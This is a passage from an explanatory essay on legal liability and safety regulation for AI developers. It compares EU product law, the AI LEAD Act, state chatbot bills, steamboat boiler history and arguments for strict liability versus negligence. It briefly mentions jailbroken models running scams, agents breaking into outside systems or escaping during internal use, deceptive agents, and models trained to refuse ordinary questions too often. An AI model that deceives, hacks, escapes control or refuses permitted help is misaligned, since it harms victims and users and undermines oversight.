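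The need to prove a defect still limits product liability claims. In Weil's example of a jailbroken model that runs an internet scam, the blasting rule would make the developer pay once the victims had traced the scam to its model. Under product liability law, the victims would also have to show that the model's safeguards were worse than they should have been. The victims may well lose if nobody yet knows how to build better safeguards.

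The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, therefore rejects this approach for the most powerful systems. It calls proof of negligence or defect an "impossible burden" when only a few companies have access to the evidence about design, training and safety, and it wants strict liability for catastrophes, with no such proof required. Sharkey and Kenneth Abraham are more hopeful in *Untangling AI Liability*. In their abstract, reproduced by LexBlog, they describe the difficulties of seeing inside AI systems as "seemingly insurmountable" and complain that these difficulties have deterred other scholars from the subject. Who is right depends largely on whether courts can make developers disclose their files and on how much courts may infer from the accident itself. European lawmakers have now legislated on both points.

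### Europe's new product law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. A directive binds governments, not companies, so each member state must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and an injured person sues under that national law. The new directive covers products first placed on the EU market or put into service there from that date.

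The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the directive to cover products supplied "after 8 December" instead of "after 9 December". The 1985 law still covered only products supplied before 9 December, so under the original wording neither law would have covered a product launched on that day. Models that were already on the market stay under the 1985 law, which does not mention software, although a sufficiently different later version might count as a new product.

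The new European Union law treats software as a product, and its preamble gives AI systems as an example. A free chatbot counts too if a company supplies it as part of its business. The law exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity. This exemption would protect a hobbyist who publishes a model, but probably not a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services.

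In the courier example, the pedestrian could sue the cart's manufacturer. If a defect in the steering model made the cart defective, she could also sue the model's developer as the maker of a component, and either company might have to pay the full amount. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable as well. The courier firm is not liable under the Directive for merely running the carts. It would become liable if it sold them under its own name, built them for its own use or substantially modified them outside the manufacturer's control.

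A product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect", or less safe than EU or national law requires. This is a version of the consumer-expectations test, and the pedestrian does not have to propose a better design. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the product's intended users, any recall and compliance with cybersecurity requirements. It also considers how the product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale affects its safety. A product does not become defective merely because someone later sells a better one.

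Old product law usually judged a machine as it was on the day it left the factory. That suits a power tool better than a model whose developer changes it every few weeks. Under the Directive, the maker remains in control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, and the court judges the product's safety as of when that control ends. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers may therefore be liable for defects it introduces years after launch, and for failing to supply an update that was necessary for safety.

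It's harder to say whether a developer still controls a model after publishing its weights. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

### Whose losses count

The Directive compensates people, not companies. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used even partly for work. The pedestrian could claim for her leg, and someone could claim for family photographs that a faulty AI agent had deleted, but a company could not claim for computers that the agent had damaged.

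The European law also excludes purely financial losses. The people Weil's imaginary agent tricked by email would have no claim under it for their stolen money unless the fraud also caused one of the kinds of damage the law lists. Porcaro expects hacking models to cause such financial losses, so the law leaves out much of the harm that worries people who compare AI with explosives.

### Proving it in a European court

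The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the Directive now requires the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The judge can keep trade secrets confidential, and can require the company to present its evidence in an understandable form. For example, a developer that handed over several million lines of training records without explanation might have to present them again in a clearer form.

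The court can then apply several presumptions, all of which the company may rebut. It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence it should have, if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage in ordinary use. A cart that swerves onto a pavement looks like an obvious malfunction, so the pedestrian may not need to learn anything about the steering model. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury.

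Someone harmed by a chatbot's medical advice is in a harder position, because wrong advice can look much like right advice. She may have to rely on a further presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult, for example because of great technical complexity. Even then she has to show that the defect or causal link she cannot prove is likely. The presumption could help a lot in countries such as Germany, where judges ordinarily want to be convinced of a fact before they accept it. It seems to add less in Ireland, where a claimant already wins by showing that her account is more likely than not.

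European judges had been moving in this direction under the old law. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. In 2017 the court allowed national courts to infer that a vaccine was defective and had caused harm from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without a scientific consensus. The pacemaker ruling could matter for AI because one claimant's evidence that a model fails dangerously often might also help people injured by other copies of it.

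### What a European developer can still argue

A company can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence gives a software company less protection than a toolmaker, because the Directive removes it when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. A component maker can also blame the design of the finished product. The steering model's developer might argue, for example, that the cart's maker had mounted the cameras too low.

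The most important defence for AI may be the state-of-the-art defence. A company is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is what was known anywhere, not only what the company's own engineers knew. This defence may protect a developer in the situation Weil describes, in which a model does something dangerous that current science could not have predicted.

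The defence applies to defects that nobody could discover, not to known defects that nobody can repair. Developers know that people can jailbreak their models, so they would have trouble calling that weakness undiscoverable. They would do better to argue that it isn't a defect, because the public isn't entitled to expect a model that nobody can jailbreak. The defence also appears to depend on what scientists learn while the company still controls the product, which gives developers of hosted models a reason to follow the research.

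Member states may keep existing rules that deny companies this defence. They may also introduce new ones for specific categories of product, if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. A country worried about AI could therefore make developers pay even for undiscoverable defects.

Contracts can't take away an injured person's rights under the Directive. Her own carelessness may reduce her compensation, but a third party's conduct does not, so a developer whose model had a security flaw would owe full compensation even if a hacker exploited it. She normally has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her claim usually expires ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

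Victims whose losses the Directive does not cover have to use other national rules, which often require proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, with rules on disclosure and causation meant to make such claims easier. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### The AI LEAD Act

The United States has no comparable federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement of the bill compared AI with a defective toy car, and one of the bill's supporters mentioned car brakes and aspirin.

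The bill would give injured people four ways to hold a developer liable. They could prove careless design, careless warnings or a broken promise about the product. They could also prove that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used it or foreseeably misused it. This last claim is for strict liability, and its wording comes almost directly from section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts.

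Elsewhere the bill follows the American Law Institute's 1998 rule and requires the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design, unless the existing one is manifestly unreasonable. Sharkey notes that most American courts have not adopted such a demanding test. It is also unclear when the requirement applies. The clause uses the phrase "unreasonably dangerous", which belongs to the strict claim, but refers to the paragraph on careless design. If the requirement applies only to claims of carelessness, a plaintiff could avoid it by bringing the strict claim, and a court would have to decide for itself what makes a design defective.

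Like the European law, the bill lets courts draw conclusions from the accident. A judge or jury could infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes were not solely to blame. Breaking a relevant safety regulation would make the product defective, but obeying one would not guarantee that it was safe. A developer that failed to warn users of a danger could argue that the danger was obvious, but the bill presumes that a danger is not obvious to anyone under 18.

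The bill covers losses that the European law excludes, including financial and reputational injury and serious emotional distress. Its definition of AI is also broad enough to cover almost any software that uses a computational method to help make predictions or decisions, which could include an ordinary spreadsheet.

A deployer such as the courier firm would be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise it could have the case against it dismissed, as long as the developer was before the court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could try to recover the money from the developer later. Developers could not use contracts to waive their liability or limit it unreasonably. This would address another of the Future of Life Institute's complaints, that developers push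 responsibility onto smaller businesses that can't test or repair the models.

The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier. States could still offer stronger protection. But Congress has shown little sign of passing the bill. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed it as "Introduced" at the end of August 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

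### New Jersey's chatbot bill

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 deals only with chatbots. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that providers would have to "ensure that use of their chatbots does not cause injury to a user". They could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care, and even if the user had got the chatbot from someone else. The bill would also restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, and would generally bar providers from keeping them for more than two years.

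The bill's supporters call chatbots products, but the duty that Giella quotes does not mention a defect. Under ordinary product liability, a toolmaker does not have to pay when someone is hurt using a hammer that has no defect. Read literally, the bill's duty would go further and make a provider pay for any injury caused by the use of its chatbot.

A similar bill in Illinois suggests a narrower reading. The synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026) describes almost the same duty, but also treats chatbots as products for strict liability "as other product liability actions". A judge might read those words as keeping the usual requirement of a defect. Lawmakers who want the wider rule would do better to state it clearly, because it would change what every chatbot company has to insure against.

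Both bills follow a model that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, wrote with other organizations. In testimony on the Illinois bill, NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, argued that treating AI systems as products subject to strict liability is a basic error and that existing laws on fraud and negligence already hold bad actors responsible. The Illinois bill went back to the House Rules Committee in March 2026, and in May EPIC (2026) was still urging legislators to advance it.

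The New Jersey bill has moved a little further. Its sponsors introduced it on 5 October 2026. Two weeks later the Assembly Public Safety and Preparedness Committee approved it and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. The bill was still there on 17 November.

The European law and the two American bills compare as follows.

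| | Who may sue | What the claimant must prove | Main defences that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | Injured people, or others acting for them | Defect, damage and causation, with help from presumptions | The defect arose later, outside the maker's control; nobody could have discovered it; the law required it |
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, groups of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect; and causation | For strict claims, someone else's substantial modification was the only cause; for warnings, the risk was obvious or unforeseeable |
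| New Jersey A5607 | Injured users | Injury from using the chatbot, and perhaps a defect | Reasonable care is not a defence, nor is the lack of a contract with the user |

### The Senate hearing

Hawley returned to the comparison on 30 September 2026, while chairing a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. AI companies had by then disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that he called the agents "a product" and argued that their makers should be responsible if they build them recklessly and the agents crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the next day that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill on liability for hacking by AI agents.

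Before the hearing, Hawley had said the bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A developer that failed to notice an obvious flaw might be negligent without being reckless, so this rule would be harder on victims than ordinary negligence law. It also differs greatly from the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley co-sponsored and under which a developer could be liable despite taking every possible care. So calling AI a product evidently doesn't settle which rule its makers should face.

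Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that state tort law could already deal with some of these cases, but he still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. He warned that criminal laws against hacking may be hard to apply because prosecutors often have to prove intent. Most Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China, while the Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards.

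The White House also prefers lawsuits to new regulation, but *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt existing American law covers agents that act on their own. Hawley's hospital, for example, could not use the European law, which compensates only people, and New Jersey's bill protects only a chatbot's users. The AI LEAD Act's headings refer to harm to businesses, but its list of who may sue includes only individuals and attorneys general. A week after the hearing, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

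## The case for testing and approval before release

Every rule described so far applies after someone gets hurt. Other writers think the history of hazardous products favours inspecting and licensing them beforehand. Steam boilers are one of the best examples, because Congress passed two quite different boiler laws within fifteen years and economists have since compared the results.

### Steamboats on the western rivers

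On 25 April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The Senate had approved a steamboat bill in January, but the House of Representatives had been refusing to pass it. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts that the disaster persuaded the House to act.

Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838) relied partly on lawsuits. If a boiler burst, courts had to treat the explosion as evidence of negligence, and the owner had to pay unless he could show that neither he nor his crew had been negligent. This was not strict liability, but it relieved victims of having to prove negligence, the hardest part of their case. Europe's presumption about obvious malfunctions now helps victims in a similar way.

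The Act also required an inspection every six months, so it was not a pure test of liability. The owner paid the inspector $5 a visit, and the Act set no standard for passing. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe many of these inspections as perfunctory or fraudulent. They add that few victims sued, partly because many steamboat owners were too poor to pay damages.

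Their figures for the Mississippi and the other western rivers imply 45 explosions in the five years before 1838 and 39 in the five years after it. Travel roughly doubled, so the risk per mile fell by more than half. But it had been falling since the 1820s, and the economists found no sign that the Act sped up the decline. Between 1848 and 1852, another 69 boats blew up and 899 people died.

Congress's 1852 Act gave passenger steamers salaried federal inspectors. They tested each boiler once a year by filling it with water under pressure, and a high-pressure boiler had to withstand one and a half times its permitted working pressure. A boat that failed could not get a licence to carry passengers. The inspectors also examined engineers and pilots, licensed them for a year at a time and could revoke a licence for negligence. They checked that the pumps could feed the boilers while the boat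 was standing still, which mattered because most explosions happened at or near a dock. Older pumps ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did, so the water level dropped and the fire weakened the exposed metal.

In the next five years there were 29 explosions and 232 deaths, although people travelled 47 per cent further. Langlois and colleagues estimate that without the Act the rate of explosions would have been more than four times as high in 1853, but less than twice as high in 1860. The Act therefore seems to have brought forward some improvements that were coming anyway. Better pumps, glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends were already spreading shortly before 1852. Explosions stayed rare from 1858 to 1860, but deaths rose to about 115 a year, from 46 a year just after the Act. Just before the Act, explosions had killed 180 people a year.

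The economists suspect that government research did more for safety than either law. In the 1830s the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society of mechanics and scientists in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers exploded. Its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry and showed that a slow rise in pressure could burst one as well as a sudden rise, which western boatmen had not believed. Few people on the rivers read the report until the Patent Office summarised it in 1849 and printed 10,000 copies. If the economists are right, public research into how AI systems fail would be worth paying for even if Congress never required approval before release.

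The 1852 Act also dropped the presumption that an explosion was evidence of negligence, a change boat owners had urged. Owners remained liable if they broke the new rules or knew about a defect, but a passenger scalded by an approved boiler had a harder case to prove than before.

### Insurers as inspectors

The federal inspectors did not cover factory boilers, and insurance companies began inspecting some of them. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, and its standards became the usual specifications for building and maintaining boilers, according to *If it were just insurance, it wouldn't be HSB*, published by its present owner, Munich Re. An insurer that has to pay for explosions has good reason to check boilers for cracks beforehand. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an actuarial paper, reports that inspection reduced claims as a share of premiums.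 It lists 26,808 cases of sediment or loose scale among the defects found in 1915.

But private inspection left many boilers dangerous. The Hartford company counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths across the country in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881). A sawmill owner could avoid inspection by going without insurance. Massachusetts passed an inspection law in 1907, two years after a boiler disaster in Brockton, and American mechanical engineers published their first boiler code in 1914. *The Crack You Cannot See*, a newsletter essay that applies this history to AI, notes that manufacturers had objected to regulation as needless government interference.

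In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thinks insurers could help make frontier AI safer, but only if the law required developers to buy cover. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the answer. He accepts that insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents, and that insurers don't always supervise their customers well enough to make up for this. He proposes that the few largest developers insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally one they own.

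### What drugs, cars and household goods could lend

American drug law offers the strictest model. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new drug. Since 1962 manufacturers have also had to show that the drug works. They test it on a few people first and then on larger groups. An AI law could similarly require developers to try a model with a small group of testers first, and to release it to the public only after officials had reviewed the results and approved it.

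Unlike a drug, which is a fixed substance with a stated use, a foundation model has thousands of uses and is updated frequently, so officials would have to decide which changes needed a new approval. Drug trials also take years, and a model would be obsolete by then. Delay can itself do harm, for example if hospitals could have used the model to find weaknesses in their computers before criminals did.

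*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey 2026), which draws lessons for AI from industrial history, treats Britain's Red Flag Acts as regulation that did unintended harm. The best-known, passed in 1865, required someone to walk ahead of each steam-powered road vehicle with a red flag. Steamboat inspection was much less of a burden. Travel on the western rivers still grew by 38 per cent in the five years after 1852, down from 50 per cent in the five years before, and a yearly pressure test was a small interruption for a boat that ran for months. How much an approval rule would delay AI depends mostly on how long the test takes.

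Under a 1966 US law, the federal government sets safety standards for cars, and manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them rather than waiting for approval. Officials buy some of the cars to check, and can order a recall. Under a similar system, AI developers would have to meet minimum standards before release but wouldn't need permission.

Probably the most serious objection to approval is that nobody has a test for the safety of a frontier model equivalent to a crash test for cars. The law requires car standards to be objective, and a crash test is objective because two laboratories that drive the same car model into the same wall at the same speed should get about the same result. A boiler that holds 165 pounds of water pressure will very probably hold 110 pounds of steam, but an AI model that refuses 10,000 dangerous requests may still comply when someone jailbreaks it. The objection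 applies less to tests of what a model can do. Officials could find out whether a model can break into a well-defended computer and require stronger safeguards if it can, though they would still have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

Officials may also choose the wrong safeguard. After 1852 the Treasury promoted a patented safety guard for steamboats that apparently worked poorly. Bernhardt (2008) describes its failure in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*. A law that required a specific AI safeguard because it is popular today could likewise mandate one that proves ineffective.

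For most household goods, American law relies on reports and recalls. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours, and the commission can seek a recall. AI developers could have the same duty to report dangerous incidents. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could also recall it much faster than a manufacturer could recall a toaster, because it can withdraw the model from everyone at once. But developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so the case for testing before release is stronger for open-weight models.

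### Shavell's four conditions

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out a general way to choose between lawsuits and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compares them on four points: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run. Liability did badly on the second and third points on the western rivers, where many owners could not pay and few victims sued.

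Suppose a chatbot tells a woman to take twice the safe dose of a medicine, and it damages her liver. The developer knows more than any official about how its model answers such questions. If it is a large company, it can afford to compensate her. She knows which chatbot she used and can show a court the conversation, although someone whose illness came on slowly might never connect it with the advice. Lawsuits cost money only when somebody has a complaint, whereas officials would have to examine every chatbot, including the harmless ones. So Shavell's conditions mostly favour liability here, though less so if the chatbot's provider is a small company with no money.

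Suppose, by contrast, that criminals use a model in a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and payment systems, causing $40 billion of harm. The developer is worth $10 billion, so it can't pay for most of the damage. It understands its model best, but security agencies know more about the attackers and about which systems are vulnerable. The victims may be unable to trace the attack to the developer's model, and a shop that lost a day's sales would probably not think a lawsuit worthwhile. Since only a few companies build such models, inspecting them would cost little compared with the harm.

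Some invented figures show how this affects the developer's decisions. If the chance of the attack is 1 per cent a year, the expected harm is $400 million a year. A safeguard that costs $80 million a year would halve the chance and so avoid $200 million of expected harm. But the developer can lose no more than $10 billion, and the victims have only an even chance of tracing the attack to its model, so it expects to pay $50 million a year. The safeguard would save the developer only $25 million a year, so it doesn't buy it. Replacing negligence with strict liability would not change this, because the developer would still have only $10 billion to lose, but a regulator could require the safeguard.

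However, the regulator has to know that the safeguard exists. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell assumes that officials have imperfect information and that companies escape paying for some of the harm they do. Under these assumptions, neither liability nor regulation is always better, and using both is generally best. Officials can require the precautions they know about, while the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to look for others.

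### Combining approval with liability

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, proposed combining certification with liability in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). A new federal agency would certify AI systems as safe, but companies would not have to apply. The makers and sellers of a certified system would be liable only for negligence. A company that sold an uncertified system would be strictly liable for any harm, and a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible.

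Scherer's plan partly answers the objection about delay, because a developer that finds the agency slow or its test misguided can release the system and accept the greater liability. But strict liability is least likely to deter a company that couldn't pay the damages anyway. The developer in the cyberattack example might well skip certification, even though its model most needs checking.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped to found the Future of Life Institute, proposes rules that become stricter as AI systems become more dangerous. He is most worried about systems that are highly autonomous, can do many kinds of work, and do it better than people. Their developers would be strictly liable for harm, and would also have to give extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before building or releasing them. Engineers in other industries give such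 guarantees in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers of weaker or more specialised systems would face lighter rules and could qualify for protection from strict liability, which would give companies a reason to build those systems instead.

A safety case avoids the need for one standard test, because the developer has to choose the evidence and defend it. But someone still has to judge the argument, and Aguirre doubts that anyone could control the systems that worry him most. His scheme would probably work as a ban on those systems until the science improved. He intends this, and also proposes legal limits on the computing power that developers may use.

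Both schemes could favour large companies. A firm with a hundred compliance lawyers can prepare a safety case more easily than a start-up, and officials who depend on the leading developers for expertise may write tests that suit those developers' products. Exempting small firms reduces the first problem but not the second. Under Scherer's plan, a lenient agency would do extra damage because its certificate would also remove a victim's strict liability claim, much as the 1852 Act removed the presumption of negligence. The AI LEAD Act avoids this by not treating compliance as proof of safety.

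People can support regulation without favoring strict liability. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, but considers regulation in advance "urgently required", partly because the fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating their models' risks. He wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to make sure that developers investigate properly.

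### What the law requires now

Current laws and commitments require much less than Scherer or Aguirre proposed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the safety bill that Anthropic had written to lawmakers about. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model by the time the model is released, but no official has to approve the plan or the model. The developer must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking the law, which includes failing to follow its own plan.

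New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. The ban would have come closer to a licensing law, though developers would still have made the first judgment about the risk themselves.

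The European Union's AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk, such as some medical and hiring systems. These systems must be checked against legal requirements before sale, but in many cases their makers may do the checking themselves. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks but don't need official approval to release a model.

These laws may help lawsuits as much as regulation. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about testing makes it hard to verify a developer's safety claims and to establish liability when something goes wrong. If a developer publishes a plan and then ignores it, an injured person's lawyer can use the plan as evidence of carelessness.

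The newest federal measure is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

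*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices. Such an audit can catch a company that breaks its own rules. But while a steamboat inspector could stop a boat from carrying passengers, an audit does not by itself stop a company from releasing a dangerous model when the company's rules allow it. Much therefore depends on the standards the auditors apply. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

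## The case for ordinary negligence

Negligence law already applies to AI developers in the United States, without a new statute or a ruling that software is a product. Ramakrishnan thinks people who compare AI with dynamite or faulty machines overlook how many different things one model can do. A foundation model can teach programming, suggest a diagnosis and answer a shop's customers, whereas courts developed strict liability for conspicuous hazards such as blasting, and for defective goods on sale. If an agent escapes while its developer is using it internally, or thieves copy carelessly stored weights, there may be no sale for product law to apply to, but a court can still ask whether the developer took reasonable care.

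### Benefits that nobody pays for

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes a company pay for all the harm it does, although the company rarely gets paid for all the good it does. Economists call the unpaid good an external benefit, and a general-purpose technology probably produces a lot of it.

Take the earlier example of a model that earns its developer $30 million and imposes $50 million of expected harm on strangers. Suppose it also brings the public $40 million of benefits that the developer can't charge for, perhaps because scientists build on discoveries made with it. Releasing the model would then leave society $20 million better off. Under strict liability, the developer would still expect to lose $20 million, so it wouldn't release the model.

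Under negligence, a court using Learned Hand's comparison could also count the public's $40 million benefit. Holding the model back would then cost $70 million and avoid only $50 million of harm, so the release would be reasonable and the developer would keep its $30 million.

This works only if courts can tell a model with large public benefits from one without them. As in the earlier example, the developer releases either model if it thinks the chance of losing in court is below 60 per cent. Negligence can stop the harmful release and allow the useful one only if developers expect courts to treat the two very differently. Yet the benefits may be spread thinly over millions of people outside the trial. Ramakrishnan accepts that juries will make mistakes, and suggests that judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early. Judges already do this in some types of cases, when they think liability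 would have intolerable consequences for the community.

The injured strangers also get nothing if the release was reasonable. Ramakrishnan deliberately says little about whether this is fair to them. He thinks that when the risks are enormous, total harm and benefit may matter more than justice between the two parties, and that the law has never settled when fairness requires strict liability. Anyone persuaded by Fletcher's argument about unequal risks would still want the strangers paid.

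### What a model will say

Liability also affects what a model does for people after its release. Ramakrishnan gives the example of users asking a chatbot about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most presumably want to avoid an overdose, but a few may use the answer to harm themselves. The developer can make the model more or less willing to answer by training it on examples and writing principles for it to follow. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it may train the model to refuse far too often. Under negligence, it should have to pay only when giving the answer was unjustified.

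His second example is a chatbot that helps doctors with diagnosis. If it invents plainly false information and a patient dies, he thinks the developer should arguably pay without proof of fault. But the chatbot might instead suggest a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, a mistake a good doctor could also have made. A developer that had to pay for every such death might withdraw the tool, which would harm the patients it would have diagnosed correctly. Strict liability might also push developers away from the public and towards business customers, because some members of the public who use chatbots are mentally ill, which raises the risk of a claim.

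Competition should reduce this effect somewhat. People can stop using a chatbot that refuses harmless questions, and a hospital can pay more for a tool that saves lives, so part of the benefit in these examples isn't external. The argument is stronger for free services and for benefits that reach people other than the customer.

These examples are also mainly objections to a broader rule than many supporters of strict liability want. Under the Rhode Island bill, for example, the developer of the diagnostic chatbot would owe nothing for a reasonable mistake, because a careful doctor who made a similar mistake wouldn't have committed a tort.

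Ramakrishnan thinks external benefits matter even if strict liability covers only dangerous capabilities. A model that finds weaknesses in software is useful both to criminals and to the engineers who fix those weaknesses. Once many such models exist, publishing another might help the engineers more than the criminals, and would let outsiders do safety research on it. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the attacks but get no credit for the repairs. He admits that nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attack or defence. The argument would be much harder to make for a model that can design new pathogens, which he agrees is an abnormally dangerous ability.

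### Subsidies

In a 2018 article that Ramakrishnan quotes, Shavell proposed keeping strict liability and subsidising activities that have external benefits. Weil proposes the same for AI, and suggests grants, tax credits and prizes. In the example, a $40 million subsidy would turn the developer's expected loss of $20 million into a gain of $20 million, so the developer would release the model. The strangers would also receive compensation, which they wouldn't under negligence.

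Ramakrishnan replies that no government could target the subsidy precisely enough. Suppose that each answer to a question about medicine doses earns the developer 1 cent, provides another 20 cents of benefit that the developer isn't paid for, and does 5 cents of expected harm. Society gains 16 cents from each answer, but under strict liability the developer loses 4 cents. A general subsidy doesn't change this, because the developer receives it even if it trains the model to refuse. The government would have to pay more than 4 cents for each answer, and then work out the right payment for legal questions, programming and thousands of other uses. Ramakrishnan doubts that legislators would pass such a scheme or that officials would have the expertise to run it.

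The government could instead pay some of the damages after a lawsuit. He points out that this would amount to a public compensation scheme for AI injuries, and that there would be little reason to make victims sue a developer first.

His reply seems right about individual answers but less convincing about whole products. A fairly crude tax credit for medical AI could keep a diagnostic tool on the market, even if it couldn't make the tool answer every question it should. Officials would have to estimate the benefits in advance, but under negligence a jury has to make much the same estimate afterwards, with less help. Still, a judge choosing a rule today has to do so without the subsidy in place.

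### Losses without a duty of care

Under current negligence law, some victims of careless AI developers would have no claim. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. American courts readily find such a duty when she suffers physical injury or property damage, but they do so only in narrow circumstances when the harm is purely financial or emotional.

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report for a client. Another company relied on the report, lent the client money and lost the money. Judge Cardozo, whose opinion in *MacPherson* had made it easier to sue manufacturers, would not let the lender recover for the accountants' negligence.

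The people tricked by the email-writing agent in Weil's example are in the same position as that lender, and Ramakrishnan thinks they would lose a negligence claim even if the developer had been careless. To show how oddly the current rule fits AI, he imagines a famous stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and starts making clever remarks about the market. Someone who loses money by following the parrot's tips can't sue the trader, and the rule treats a fraudulent AI agent the same way as the parrot. The rule also gives no remedy to a child severely distressed by a chatbot's sexual conversation, or to an innocent shopper locked in by a store's automated security system.

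A general duty to avoid causing distress would go too far. Many users grieved when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, and such a duty might have allowed them to sue. Similarly, a general duty not to enable fraud could expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit whenever a former pupil committed fraud.

Ramakrishnan therefore wants courts to recognise a narrower duty. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release systems whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person committed them. He argues that a developer is more closely connected to the fraud than the teacher is, because it created both the agent and its tendency to deceive. Leading developers have also promised governments to guard against such behaviour. He cites as precedent *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment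 bank for carelessly supervising an employee who had committed fraud. The loss was purely financial, but the court emphasised that the bank knew or should have known that this employee might defraud someone.

The Rhode Island bill uses a similar test, but Ramakrishnan's victim must also prove that the developer was careless.

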